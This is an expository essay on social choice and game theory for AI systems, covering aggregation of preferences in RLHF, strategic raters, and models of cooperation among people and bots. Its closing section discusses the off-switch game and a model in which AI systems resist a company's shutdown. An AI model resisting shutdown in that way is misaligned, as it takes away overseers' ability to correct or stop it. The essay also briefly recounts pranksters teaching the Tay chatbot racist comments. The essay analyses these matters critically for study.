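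Suppose an AI system controls the thermostat in an office where three people want 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each likes other temperatures less the further they are from that. If the system sets the temperature to the average of their reports, the person who wants 25 can get it by reporting 37. If it uses the middle report, which is 20, reporting a higher number doesn't change the temperature, and reporting one below 20 makes the room colder.

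The choice of procedure changes the result even for Ann, Bob and Cem, who have only two options.

| Procedure, with honest reports | Chance of X | Total payoff | Strategyproof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 100% | 1.00 | No |
| Add the ratings and charge for losses | 100% | 1.00, before charges | Yes, unless people collude |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0.80 | Yes |
| Let a randomly chosen person decide | 33% | 0.87 | Yes |
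| Make the worst-off person's average payoff as high as possible | 29% | 0.86 | No |

Under the last procedure, Bob gains by understating how much he likes Y, because the system then underestimates how well off he is and makes Y more likely. A modeller who expects people to lie therefore has to work out from the procedure whether they will overstate or understate their preferences.

### Learning from choices that cost something

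*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the assistance game to several people with different payoffs. It shows that Gibbard's result carries over when people teach a robot by demonstration and care little about the demonstrations. The more they care about the demonstrations, the more they lose by misrepresenting their preferences.

The "bandit apprentice" game is named after a standard problem about choosing between slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each person knows what every option is worth to them. On each turn, the robot can choose an option itself or let one person choose, and it sees the person's choice but not their payoff. In the simplest version, everyone first has the same number of turns, and then the robot makes a single choice, aiming for the highest total payoff.

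Suppose someone values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. She loses at least 0.1 each time she picks something other than her favourite, and she can gain at most 0.5, the value of her favourite, by misleading the robot. She therefore cannot benefit from picking other options more than five times, so if she has more than ten turns, she will pick her favourite most of the time. The robot can treat each person's most frequent choice as a vote and choose the option with the most votes. Nobody then gains by hiding their favourite, even though there are three options and no dictator.

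Even one turn each reduces the incentive to lie. A follow-up paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), compares votes that only state a preference with votes that also give the voter the option she picks. Suppose a voter values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote leads to a three-way tie, worth a third on average, while voting for her second choice secures 0.4, so she does better by lying if votes only state a preference. If she also receives what she votes for, honesty earns 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying earns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. With three people and three options, a third of possible preferences can ever give someone a reason to lie when votes only state a preference, compared with a ninth when voters also receive the option they pick.

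The follow-up applies the idea to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from its users, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences. Those consequences may have to be large, though. In their simulation of a robot learning from two people on a grid, the strategic person became honest only when the weight on the payoff from the demonstration itself rose above 100.

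Honest demonstrations also don't show how much people value the options they don't choose. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would ever choose it. Seeing a person's favourite is enough when the robot serves only her, but a robot that serves several people and sees only their favourites can keep choosing options with a lower total for as long as it runs.

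Fickinger and colleagues propose a form of shared control to bring out the rest of people's preferences. In each round, everyone chooses an option in turn, and the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not picked it before. People who prefer good things sooner therefore pick their favourite option first, then their second favourite, and so on. An option earns 1 point from a person who picks it first, 1/2 from one who picks it second, and so on. At the end, the robot chooses an option at random half the time, and otherwise chooses with probabilities proportional to the points.

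The randomness helps limit the worst-case loss, but it makes the method weak in easy cases. If both people in the example rank all three options, the final choice is worth about 0.66 on average, hardly better than the 0.6 they would get if the robot followed one person's favourite.

### Chatbots trained on many people's ratings

The largest AI systems that serve many people are chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, which gives each answer a single score, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Raters face no built-in penalty for misreporting which answer they prefer.

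Training one reward model on the choices of people who disagree amounts to using a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with enough data and a separate score for every answer, the model ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. This is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Real reward models can't set each answer's score separately, because they use the same parameters to score all of them. The paper describes a proof that, of two answers, such a model can give the lower score to the one every rater prefers.

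*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far the trained chatbot can fall short of what people want on average. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average payoff to the average payoff people actually get. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and raters choose by the noisy-choice formula.

Suppose the noise is 0.2. A fifth of raters value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When raters compare A with another answer, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second group picks it 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also win half of theirs, even though A's average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. If each rater makes only one comparison, the data don't distinguish A from the other answers, and a method choosing among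 100 answers would pick A about once in 100 tries.

The cause is the shape of the noisy-choice curve. The first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second group's, but it moves their choices only four times as far from 50%. With β equal to 1 divided by the noise, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

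They also prove that RLHF's distortion is always greater than this figure and at most its square if there is no limit on how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point.

| Noise in raters' choices | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 0.2 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable raters make the worst case worse. A rater who hardly ever errs picks her preferred answer whether she likes it slightly better or much better, so her choices don't show how strong her preference is.

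In practice, developers limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour. Under this limit, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β, while an alternative called Nash learning still keeps its worst case as low as possible. Nash learning sets up a zero-sum game between two candidate chatbots, which is won by the one whose answer more raters prefer, and uses the equilibrium strategy. If raters are split like Ann, Bob and Cem over A, B and C, that strategy is to give each answer a third of the time.

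These are worst cases, and real disagreements can be much milder. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. Their method, which can give different groups different answers, reduced this to 1.08. A system that can do this avoids much of the conflict. If Ann could go to X while Bob and Cem went to Y, the total would be 1.8. But this isn't possible when a single decision must apply to everyone, as with a team trip or a rule about what a chatbot may tell anyone about explosives.

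Asking raters better questions would also help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and their proportions. How long a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strongly she feels.

### Raters who try to steer the result

So far, the raters have been honest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of two raters lies, much as Bob did. In everyday terms, one rater cares only about warmth and the other only about detail. The chatbot can be balanced, with 0.5 of each, or warm, with 0.75 warmth and no detail. If both rate honestly, the balanced version is chosen because its total rating is 1, against 0.75 for the warm one. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth,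 her rating of the balanced version drops to 0 and its total drops to 0.5. The warm version is then chosen, which raises her payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0.

They prove that one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit to the raters. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one rater dictate the result or limit it to two possible outcomes. The dictator may have the opposite preferences to everyone else, and the two outcomes may be ones that nobody wants.

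Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the problem in the same way as in the thermostat example. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, takes the middle value across raters for each feature, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. The more examples a rater rates, the less she can gain by lying. This guarantee holds only if the chatbot can have any combination of features, so that making it warmer never forces it to be less detailed.

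The method also approaches the best total as the number of raters grows, but only if the median preference approaches the average. This doesn't happen in groups like Ann, Bob and Cem, whose preferences for X over Y are 1, −0.4 and −0.4. Their median is −0.4, which favours Y, while their average is +0.07, which favours X. Both numbers would stay the same in a group with a thousand copies of each person.

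*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion about RLHF. Developers usually pool raters' comparisons without recording who made them. If the chatbot's users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw, the pooled system has the same effect on people as one that picks a rater at random for each question and follows her choice. This procedure is strategyproof if raters never err.

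The two results are consistent because Kleine Buening and colleagues studied methods that estimate each rater's payoffs separately, where exaggeration can change the estimates. A click in a pooled dataset shows only which answer a rater prefers, so raters cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. For the same reason, pooled RLHF cannot measure how strongly people feel, which causes the distortion. The protection against misreporting also depends on the chatbot varying its answers as the raters do. If it always gives the top-scoring answer, it follows the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a proof that raters can then gain by misreporting. For example, a rater could click against her favourite answer's strongest rival whenever that rival appears.

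When a randomly chosen rater decides, the worst-case loss has no limit, because a few people may care enormously about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this method on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The method lost only a limited share of the best possible total utility, because the disagreements were not of that kind.

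Developers could also pay raters to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes VCG-style charges for training and older schemes that can reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

All this work proves what a strategic rater could do, and says little about how many raters do it. Someone paid to compare thousands of answers on subjects she has no stake in has little reason to bother, unlike the pranksters who trained Tay or an organised political campaign. (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many honest ratings express a real preference at all.)

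### Whether to add payoffs at all

The calculations above treat the highest total as the goal. The best-known argument for this is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group's choices are consistent in the way expected utility requires, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its choices maximise a weighted sum of its members' payoffs.

The theorem does not supply the weights or a common unit for comparing people. Fickinger and colleagues assume in the bandit game that each person's values add up to 1. Rescaling Ann, Bob and Cem's values this way makes Y worth 1 each to Bob and Cem, so Y wins by 2 to 1, although nobody's wishes have changed. Treating people equally can mean giving every unit of payoff equal weight or giving everyone the same total to distribute, and the two lead to different trips.

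A sum also ignores how payoffs are spread across people. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, so both average 2. Multiplying payoffs instead of adding them favours the first answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. But a developer with only one comparison per rater cannot use this rule, because the comparisons look the same whether everyone is indifferent or two camps strongly disagree.

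Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the sum but add a floor below which nobody's payoff may fall. If Bob and Cem must each get at least 0.2 on average, the assistant books X half the time and the total falls from 1 to 0.9. This has the same effect as giving Bob's and Cem's payoffs 1.25 times the weight of Ann's. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, some were worse off than under random answers, whether the system maximised the sum, used pooled RLHF or let a random rater decide. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. Whoever sets the floors and weights has considerable power, though developers already exercise it when they choose which raters to hire.

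Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, a proposal he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* records an exchange about whose preferences those are. The magazine had argued that aligning AI must mean recognising many different belief systems and cultural outlooks that have no common measure. Russell replied that he didn't disagree but that such differences were far from impossible to handle, and gave the example of a simple AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. He added that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe.

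I think the second point is stronger than the first. Getting a dilemma wrong is different from wiping out humanity, and avoiding extinction doesn't require fine comparisons between people. But a sum assumes a common measure, and the magazine denied that there is one.

Russell lists some of the difficulties in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). One is the "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary being that gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that maximising the sum of everyone's utility would mean giving it everything. Another is the "Somalia problem", in which a household robot that cares equally about everyone leaves its owner to help people in greater need, so few people would buy one.

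According to the slides, Harsanyi's argument requires people to agree about the probabilities of future events. In work by Critch, Russell and Desai on cases where people disagree, the AI system gives more weight to those whose predictions come true. For example, Ann and Bob might start with equal weights, with Ann putting the chance of sun at 80% and Bob putting it at 20%. If the day is sunny, Ann then has four times Bob's weight. Both can accept this in advance, because each expects to be right.

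Some people also want others to do badly. Suppose Bob resents Ann's enjoyment so much that X is worth −0.3 to him. The total for X falls to 0.7, so Y wins. In his slides, Russell proposes giving no weight to such preferences, in which he includes sadism, pride and envy. X would win again if Bob's resentment were not counted.

This rule is most appealing for sadism. Pride and envy are harder to separate from ordinary wants, such as wanting a better house than the neighbours have. A system that leaves out pride and envy also no longer simply satisfies people's preferences, because someone has to decide which ones count. The rule also gives Bob a new reason to lie. If he says that the long flight to X makes him ill, the assistant will count his −0.3 in full, and it cannot tell from his ratings alone whether the flight or Ann is the reason.

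## Modelling populations of people and AI systems

A model of a city can't weigh each person's wishes separately, as an assistant that serves three people can, because the number of cases grows too fast. If 100 people each follow one of three strategies, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign the strategies. Modellers use two shortcuts. An evolutionary game tracks only how many players use each strategy, which leaves 5,151 cases for the same 100 people. A mean-field game has each player respond to the average behaviour of all the others. Both treat people who follow the same strategy as interchangeable, so they lose accuracy when it matters which person follows which strategy, for example when a few people have far more followers than the rest.

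### How a strategy spreads

Suppose a share x of a population cooperates and the rest defect, and the two strategies earn average payoffs of f_C and f_D. The replicator equation gives the rate at which x changes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Cooperation spreads when cooperators earn more than defectors and declines when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone does the same thing, because there is no other strategy to copy.

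The equation comes from biology, where offspring inherit their parents' behaviour. Among people, imitation takes the place of reproduction. In a common version, one person compares her payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))].

This is the noisy-choice formula again, with β equal to 1 divided by the noise. When β is small, the population changes slowly, following the replicator equation.

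An AI system "reproduces" when a company keeps it in service, runs more copies of it or trains a new version to behave like it. Its payoff should then be whatever the company selects for, such as subscriptions, even if users care about something else. In most of the models below, the AI systems' strategies are fixed and only the people change theirs.

In the crossing game, the outcome depends on who copies whom. If driverless cars meet only each other, going spreads until one car in 102 goes, as in the mixed equilibrium, except that no car randomises. Now suppose pedestrians meet cars, and each group copies only its own members. If slightly fewer than one car in 102 goes, pedestrians do better by going, so more of them go. Going then becomes worse for cars, so even fewer cars go. Eventually every pedestrian goes and every car yields, or the reverse from a different starting point.

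### Machines that give, obey or copy

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Suppose five players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pot. The contributions are tripled and shared equally among all five. If everyone gives, each player gains 2 units. But a player gets back only 0.6 of the unit she gives, so giving loses her 0.4 whatever the others do.

Suppose the other four players are now machines that always give. She receives 2.4 from their contributions whether or not she gives, so giving still costs her 0.4. If one of the machines copies her choice instead, 2 units go into the pot when she gives. She gets back 1.2 for the 1 she paid, so giving leaves her 0.2 better off.

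Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, derive the general condition. Let r be the number by which the pot is multiplied, k the number of other players and ρ the share of them that copy her. Her decision to give adds 1 + ρk units, of which she gets back r/(k + 1) each, so giving pays when

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

In a group of five, the multiplier has to be at least 5 if no machine copies her, 2.5 if one does, and 1.67 if two do. If all four do, any multiplier above 1 is enough.

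Hintze and Adami tested three policies on 1,024 simulated people over 10,000 generations. In each generation, strategies that earned more left more copies, and a few changed at random.

| Policy for the machines | What the simulated people came to do |
|---|---|
| Always give | Gave no more than without machines |
| Follow the person's instructions | Made the machines give, but gave no more themselves |
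| Copy the person | Gave at much lower multipliers, as the formula predicts |

When people could control the machines, they left the machines to contribute to the public good, but people needed the same multiplier as before to start giving. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports that giving people control backfired.

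Whether copying succeeds depends on who supplies the machine's contribution. In the simulation, the person never does. If she had to supply it without receiving the machine's share of the pot, she would put in 2 and get back 1.2 when she gave. Hintze and Adami give the example of a self-driving car that lets another driver merge. That driver loses nothing, but a passenger in the self-driving car might object to the delay.

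The result also depends on whom the machines copy. Each simulated game counts only one person's score, and all the machines in that game copy that person. In a real group of four people and one machine, the machine cannot copy everyone. If it copies one of them at random, a person who gives one unit raises the total by 1.25 units on average and gets back 0.75, so she loses by giving. With three people and two machines, she would break even.

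Hintze and Adami acknowledge that perfect copying is an idealisation. With one copying machine and a multiplier of 3, giving benefits a person only if the machine matches their choice at least five times out of six.

### Helping everyone, or only those who help

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) presents another model, in which machines that always cooperate do much better. Players meet in pairs for a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to themselves. "Samaritan" machines help everyone. "Discriminatory" machines help only people who cooperate, and they recognise these people perfectly.

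Let α be the machines' share of the population. With discriminatory machines, cooperators lose c by helping but receive αb more help than defectors on average, so cooperation spreads when α is above c/b. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, machines have to make up more than half of the population for cooperation to spread. If the machines classified people correctly only 90% of the time, they would have to make up more than 62.5%.

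With Samaritan machines, cooperators always earn c less than defectors, because both receive the same help. Cooperation can still spread because people in this model also copy the machines. The copying formula leaves some chance of imitating a player who earns less, and the machines never copy anyone back. In a very large population, the equations of Booker and colleagues imply that everyone ends up cooperating once α reaches 1 − e^(−βc). (The preprint's shortened formula for this threshold has a slip, so the figures below use the longer formula from which it comes.)

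| β, how strongly payoffs guide copying | Samaritan share needed | Discriminatory share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Samaritan machines therefore work better when people pay little attention to payoffs in deciding whom to copy, and discriminatory machines work better when people pay close attention. Booker and colleagues call the first kind of society slow-moving and the second fast-moving. Their simulations on two kinds of network gave similar results for Samaritan machines.

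The published version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma through Discriminatory and Samaritan AIs* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), adds that people cooperate more if they can recognise machines and ignore the machines' payoffs when deciding whether to copy them. For example, if 10% of the population are Samaritan machines and β is 1, the equations predict that about 6% of people cooperate. This rises to 12% if people ignore the machines' payoffs.

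These results are consistent with those of Hintze and Adami, whose simulated people copy only other people. In both models, unconditional help leaves the incentive to cooperate unchanged. Whether it spreads cooperation depends on whether people copy machines, and neither model provides evidence about that because neither involved real people.

### When people disagree about who deserves help

A machine that helps only cooperators needs a way to identify them. People often rely on reputation, helping those they have seen help others or heard have done so. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. It can break down when people disagree about someone's reputation. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she saw him let someone down. Cem didn't see Bob do this, so he thinks Ann treated Bob unfairly and refuses to help her. Someone who thinks well of Ann then thinks badly of Cem for refusing.

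*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models 100 people who hold private opinions of each other and sometimes interact with an AI system. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only people they think well of. Without the AI system, there was almost no cooperation under three of the paper's four rules for judging others, even when the person helped gained much more than the helper lost.

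An AI that helped only people it thought well of raised cooperation under all four rules. A few interactions were enough under the two more lenient rules, which never count helping as bad. The two stricter rules required many more, and cooperation then rose suddenly. An AI that always helped reduced cooperation under the lenient rules. People in this model do not copy the AI, and a good reputation is less valuable when the AI helps everyone.

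Once the discriminating AI was common enough, most of the simulated people helped everyone and left it to the AI to penalise defectors. Pires and Santos assume that all copies of the AI share one opinion of each person. This prevents the copies from disagreeing, but it also means that every copy would refuse to help someone the AI wrongly considers bad. They say that they do not endorse algorithmic discrimination.

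### How many machines is too many?

In Hintze and Adami's model, more copying machines always make cooperation easier, but on a social network there can be too many. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) place bots at random on a network where people play with their neighbours and copy those who do well. Some bots return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, while others are neutral and neither give nor take anything.

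Suppose everyone has four neighbours and a helper gives up half as much as the recipient gains. People then cooperate more than half the time in the long run if at least a third of the network consists of reciprocating bots, or two-thirds of neutral ones. Neutral bots increase cooperation because they occupy places that defectors might otherwise fill, so cooperators meet fewer people who exploit them.

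In this example, Fu and colleagues' formula gives a best share of reciprocating bots of about 60%, although it becomes less accurate once bots outnumber people. Above that share, cooperation falls back towards half because people in this model learn only from other people, and those surrounded by bots have hardly anyone to learn from. Hintze and Adami's players avoid this problem because they copy strategies from the whole population.

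"Cooperation wins" here means only that people cooperate more than half the time. The mathematics assumes that payoffs slightly influence whom people copy. Fu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models controlled the bots, and again found that an intermediate number of bots worked best. No people took part, so the 60% is not a recommendation for a real platform.

### When everyone responds to the average

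Evolutionary models assume that people copy what worked for others, whereas mean-field games assume that they look ahead and choose a best response to the population's average behaviour rather than to each other player. If one person among 10,000 switches, the average changes by at most 0.01 percentage points, so she can treat it as fixed. Everyone's best responses together must also produce the average that everyone expected, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

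Suppose thousands of office workers each decide whether to let an AI system write their reports. If a share m of them delegate, delegating is worth 4m − 2 hours a week to each. A lone delegator loses two hours to correcting errors, but if everyone delegates, shared templates make it worth two hours. If workers choose with a noise of 0.5, the share who delegate when they expect m is

B(m) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(4m − 2)/0.5)].

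A fixed point is a value of m for which B(m) = m. If everyone expects 30% to delegate, only 17% do. If they then expect 17%, only 7% do, and so on until the share settles at about 2%. Starting from 70%, it settles at 98%. A share of 50% is also a fixed point, but the smallest disturbance moves the population away from it. The same people with the same payoffs can therefore end up with almost nobody delegating or almost everybody, depending on what they expect at the start. If the noise is 1 or more, only the fixed point at 50% remains.

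Full mean-field games extend the same calculation over time. A computer starts with an estimate of how the average will develop, works backwards from the end to find each player's best plan, and then works forwards to calculate the average those plans produce. It repeats this until the estimate matches the result.

A standard mean-field game uses one average for everyone. *Parasitic Masquerade* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2026) uses a network version with four groups, and a table of weights sets how strongly each group influences the others. Two groups are people, experts and casual users, each with a level of knowledge between 0 and 1. The other two are machines, one cooperative and one "extractive". Only people can observe the world directly, and machines learn about it through them. Investigating takes less effort the more a person knows.

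When the settings made casual users depend heavily on machines, the users' average knowledge rose from 0.07 to more than 0.8, and by most measures they appeared to be learning well. But they ended up with nearly identical levels of knowledge, and their effort fell to zero before the end. Hu-Bolz and Stovold conclude that a parasitic relationship can look like productive learning.

The equations don't fully support this conclusion. In the model, effort always moves people's beliefs towards the truth, even when machines prompted the effort. The model can therefore show people becoming dependent, but not learning something false. To measure influence, Hu-Bolz and Stovold removed the links between people and machines and reran the model. The machines' behaviour changed more than the people's. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as machines extracting from people, but it could equally mean that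 people were steering the machines.

As in the office example, the same settings could lead to two outcomes. Casual users who started with little knowledge could get stuck because investigating took too much effort. With slightly more noise, some learned enough that investigating became easier, and the group then jumped to high knowledge and high dependence. These results come from simulations in which Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the extractive behaviour by hand. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether machines would develop it on their own.

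### Whether to check what an AI system produces

The office example assumed that delegating becomes more attractive as more people do it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) examines why this might happen and why the result could be bad for everyone. People can use AI output in several ways, from working through the reasoning themselves to accepting the output by default. They can switch between these depending on how much they trust the system, what errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Someone who wants fast results and starts out trusting the system may never stop accepting its output, because errors she doesn't notice do not reduce her trust.

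Hila models the choice between checking and delegating as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone benefits from reliable information, but each person bears the cost of her own checking. Another part of the paper adapts the economist Brian Arthur's theory of lock-in, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The payoff from delegating is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where n is the share of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the result, C is the effort and r is the benefit of doing what others do. Quality eventually falls as n rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

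Hila gives no numbers, but an example shows that these two descriptions can conflict. Suppose checked work has a quality of 1 and takes an effort of 1. Delegated work takes half the effort, and its quality is 0.9 if nobody else delegates and falls to 0.4 if everyone does. Checkers also get a benefit equal to r times the share of people who check.

| Payoff to a person | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
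| Everyone checks | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| She alone delegates | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Everyone delegates | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| She alone checks | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In both columns, people would be better off if everyone checked than if everyone delegated. When r is 0.7, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and people delegate even if everyone else checks. When r is 0.9, it is an assurance game, in which universal checking and universal delegating are both stable. A population can then move from delegating to checking if more than 87.5% of people switch together.

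Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome can depend on how people already behave if an institution penalises delegating. With r at 0.7, delegating is better than checking by 0.1 when everyone checks and by 0.5 when everyone delegates. A penalty of 0.2 would keep people checking if everyone already did, but would not get them to start checking again once everyone delegated. Rules about AI use may need to be much stricter if they are introduced after delegating has become common.

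Hila describes three ways individual habits can produce a collective result. People's separate choices can add up, people can influence those around them, or institutions can set rules on disclosure and audits. People who see colleagues delegate would tend to delegate too, while open discussion of what is acceptable could create obligations to check. Hila also thinks some people will keep checking because they value understanding, so a population may remain mixed. These arguments are theoretical, with no simulation or data behind them, and the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are only ranked. They are not enough to determine which column of the table is closer to reality.

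### What groups of real people do

Experiments with human groups support some parts of these theories better than others. A student thesis by Smith gives some support to the prediction that generous machines do not make people more generous. People played a public goods game with ChatGPT, which contributed more than they did. They free-rode on generous players, whether human or AI, and knowing more about their opponents did not significantly change what they contributed.

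Machines that respond to people are harder to assess. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis gave an early demonstration that bots could help a group, though the task involved coordination rather than giving. They placed bots in networks of people who had to coordinate with their neighbours, and the whole group coordinated better when bots in central positions sometimes acted at random. A little randomness can help when a group is stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve alone, much as noise freed the casual users in Hu-Bolz and Stovold's simulation.

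The later experiment in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* is closer to the models of cooperation. In it, 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks. In some networks, bots intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. This worked better than adding bots that played tit-for-tat, repeating their partner's last move. Hintze and Adami recommend machines that reciprocate, as do Fu and colleagues, but neither model lets people change partners, so both may leave out a more effective way to support cooperation.

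People can also react to AI when it doesn't change the payoffs. In the group experiment by Dominik Atella-Suri and Kube, 241 people in Germany each received 20 tokens. They played once in groups of four, and each token in the common pot returned 0.4 to every member. The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to consult AI. About half knew that nobody in their group was allowed to consult it, while the others knew that some members might be using it.

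| Average | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed, out of 20 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Contribution they thought others considered appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Contribution they expected from others | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Effort in the weakest-link game, out of 20 | 12.6 | 10.4 |

Contributions fell by 22%, a drop that only just met the usual standard of statistical significance. In the weakest-link game, the group's return depends on its least hard-working member, so each person does best to match the lowest effort among the others. Effort in this game fell when others could use AI, although Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that it would rise because AI advice might help a group to settle on the best outcome.

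The models of imitation above would not predict the fall in contributions, because giving cost the same in both conditions. Expectations do not fully explain it either, since people expected others to contribute only slightly less. What they believed others considered appropriate changed most clearly. They also felt less close to members who might use AI. A modeller could represent this as a lower payoff from following a norm, but would need to measure that payoff again in each setting.

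The wording may also have contributed. People in the second condition learned that they had to follow a rule that did not apply to everyone in their group, and some may have given less because this seemed unfair. If so, people might also give less if others could use a calculator.

A population model that treats "using AI" as a single strategy would miss differences between chatbots. Atella-Suri and Kube asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast 100 times each how many tokens to contribute. ChatGPT recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini did so 43 times and recommended contributing all 20 tokens 54 times. Suspicion of AI advice was therefore reasonable for ChatGPT but less so for Gemini.

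*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026), by contrast, finds that when people believe one member of their group is an AI, cooperation depends on how members behave, and it makes little difference whether they are human or AI. The two results may be compatible, because Atella-Suri and Kube's participants made their choices without seeing what anyone else did. People might start out wary of AI and then respond to what the group does. If so, a model fitted to one-off choices would exaggerate the long-run effect of AI on cooperation. Having the same groups play for 20 rounds, with and without permission to use AI, would show whether the gap in cooperation closes.

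## Judging whether a model's result holds for a real society

Researchers can check some population models against groups of people in a laboratory, but they can't rerun the history of a whole society. A reader can still remove a model's simplifying assumptions one at a time and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Humanity as one player

The off-switch game has one human and one robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, these could represent the human race and all AI systems combined. They leave adding a second human to future work. Salib and Goldstein base their whole argument on a game between "humans" and "AIs".

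In a model that treats humanity as one player, that player bears all the consequences of its decisions, which real decision-makers rarely do. Suppose a company can gain 100 by releasing an AI system early, at an average cost of 10 to itself and 500 to everyone else. Humanity as a single player would not release it, because the total cost of 510 exceeds the gain. The company would, because its own cost is only 10, and society as a whole would lose 410 on average. Liability law could prevent the release by making the company pay for more than 18% of the harm to others. The one-player model can't represent this effect, because its only human player already bears every cost.

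A second company adds another problem. Let both companies have the same choice, and let 100 of the 500 fall on the rival.

| First company's payoff, then the second's | Second releases | Second holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First releases | −10, −10 | 90, −100 |
| First holds back | −100, 90 | 0, 0 |

Releasing is the dominant strategy for both companies, so they face a prisoner's dilemma within the player called "humans". Agreeing to hold back would save everyone else 800 but each company only 10, so neither company has much reason to seek an agreement.

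Salib and Goldstein defend modelling many people as a single player by pointing out that classic models of war treat whole nations this way. They add that law coordinates millions of people around shared expectations. Judges, police and even soldiers will by default enforce a company's right to shut down an AI system it owns, and changing that default is slow. If the AI resisted, many people and probably the government would side with the company.

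This defence works better for the fight than for the decision to start it, which the company would make alone. Splitting the human side into separate players therefore strengthens the prediction of conflict.

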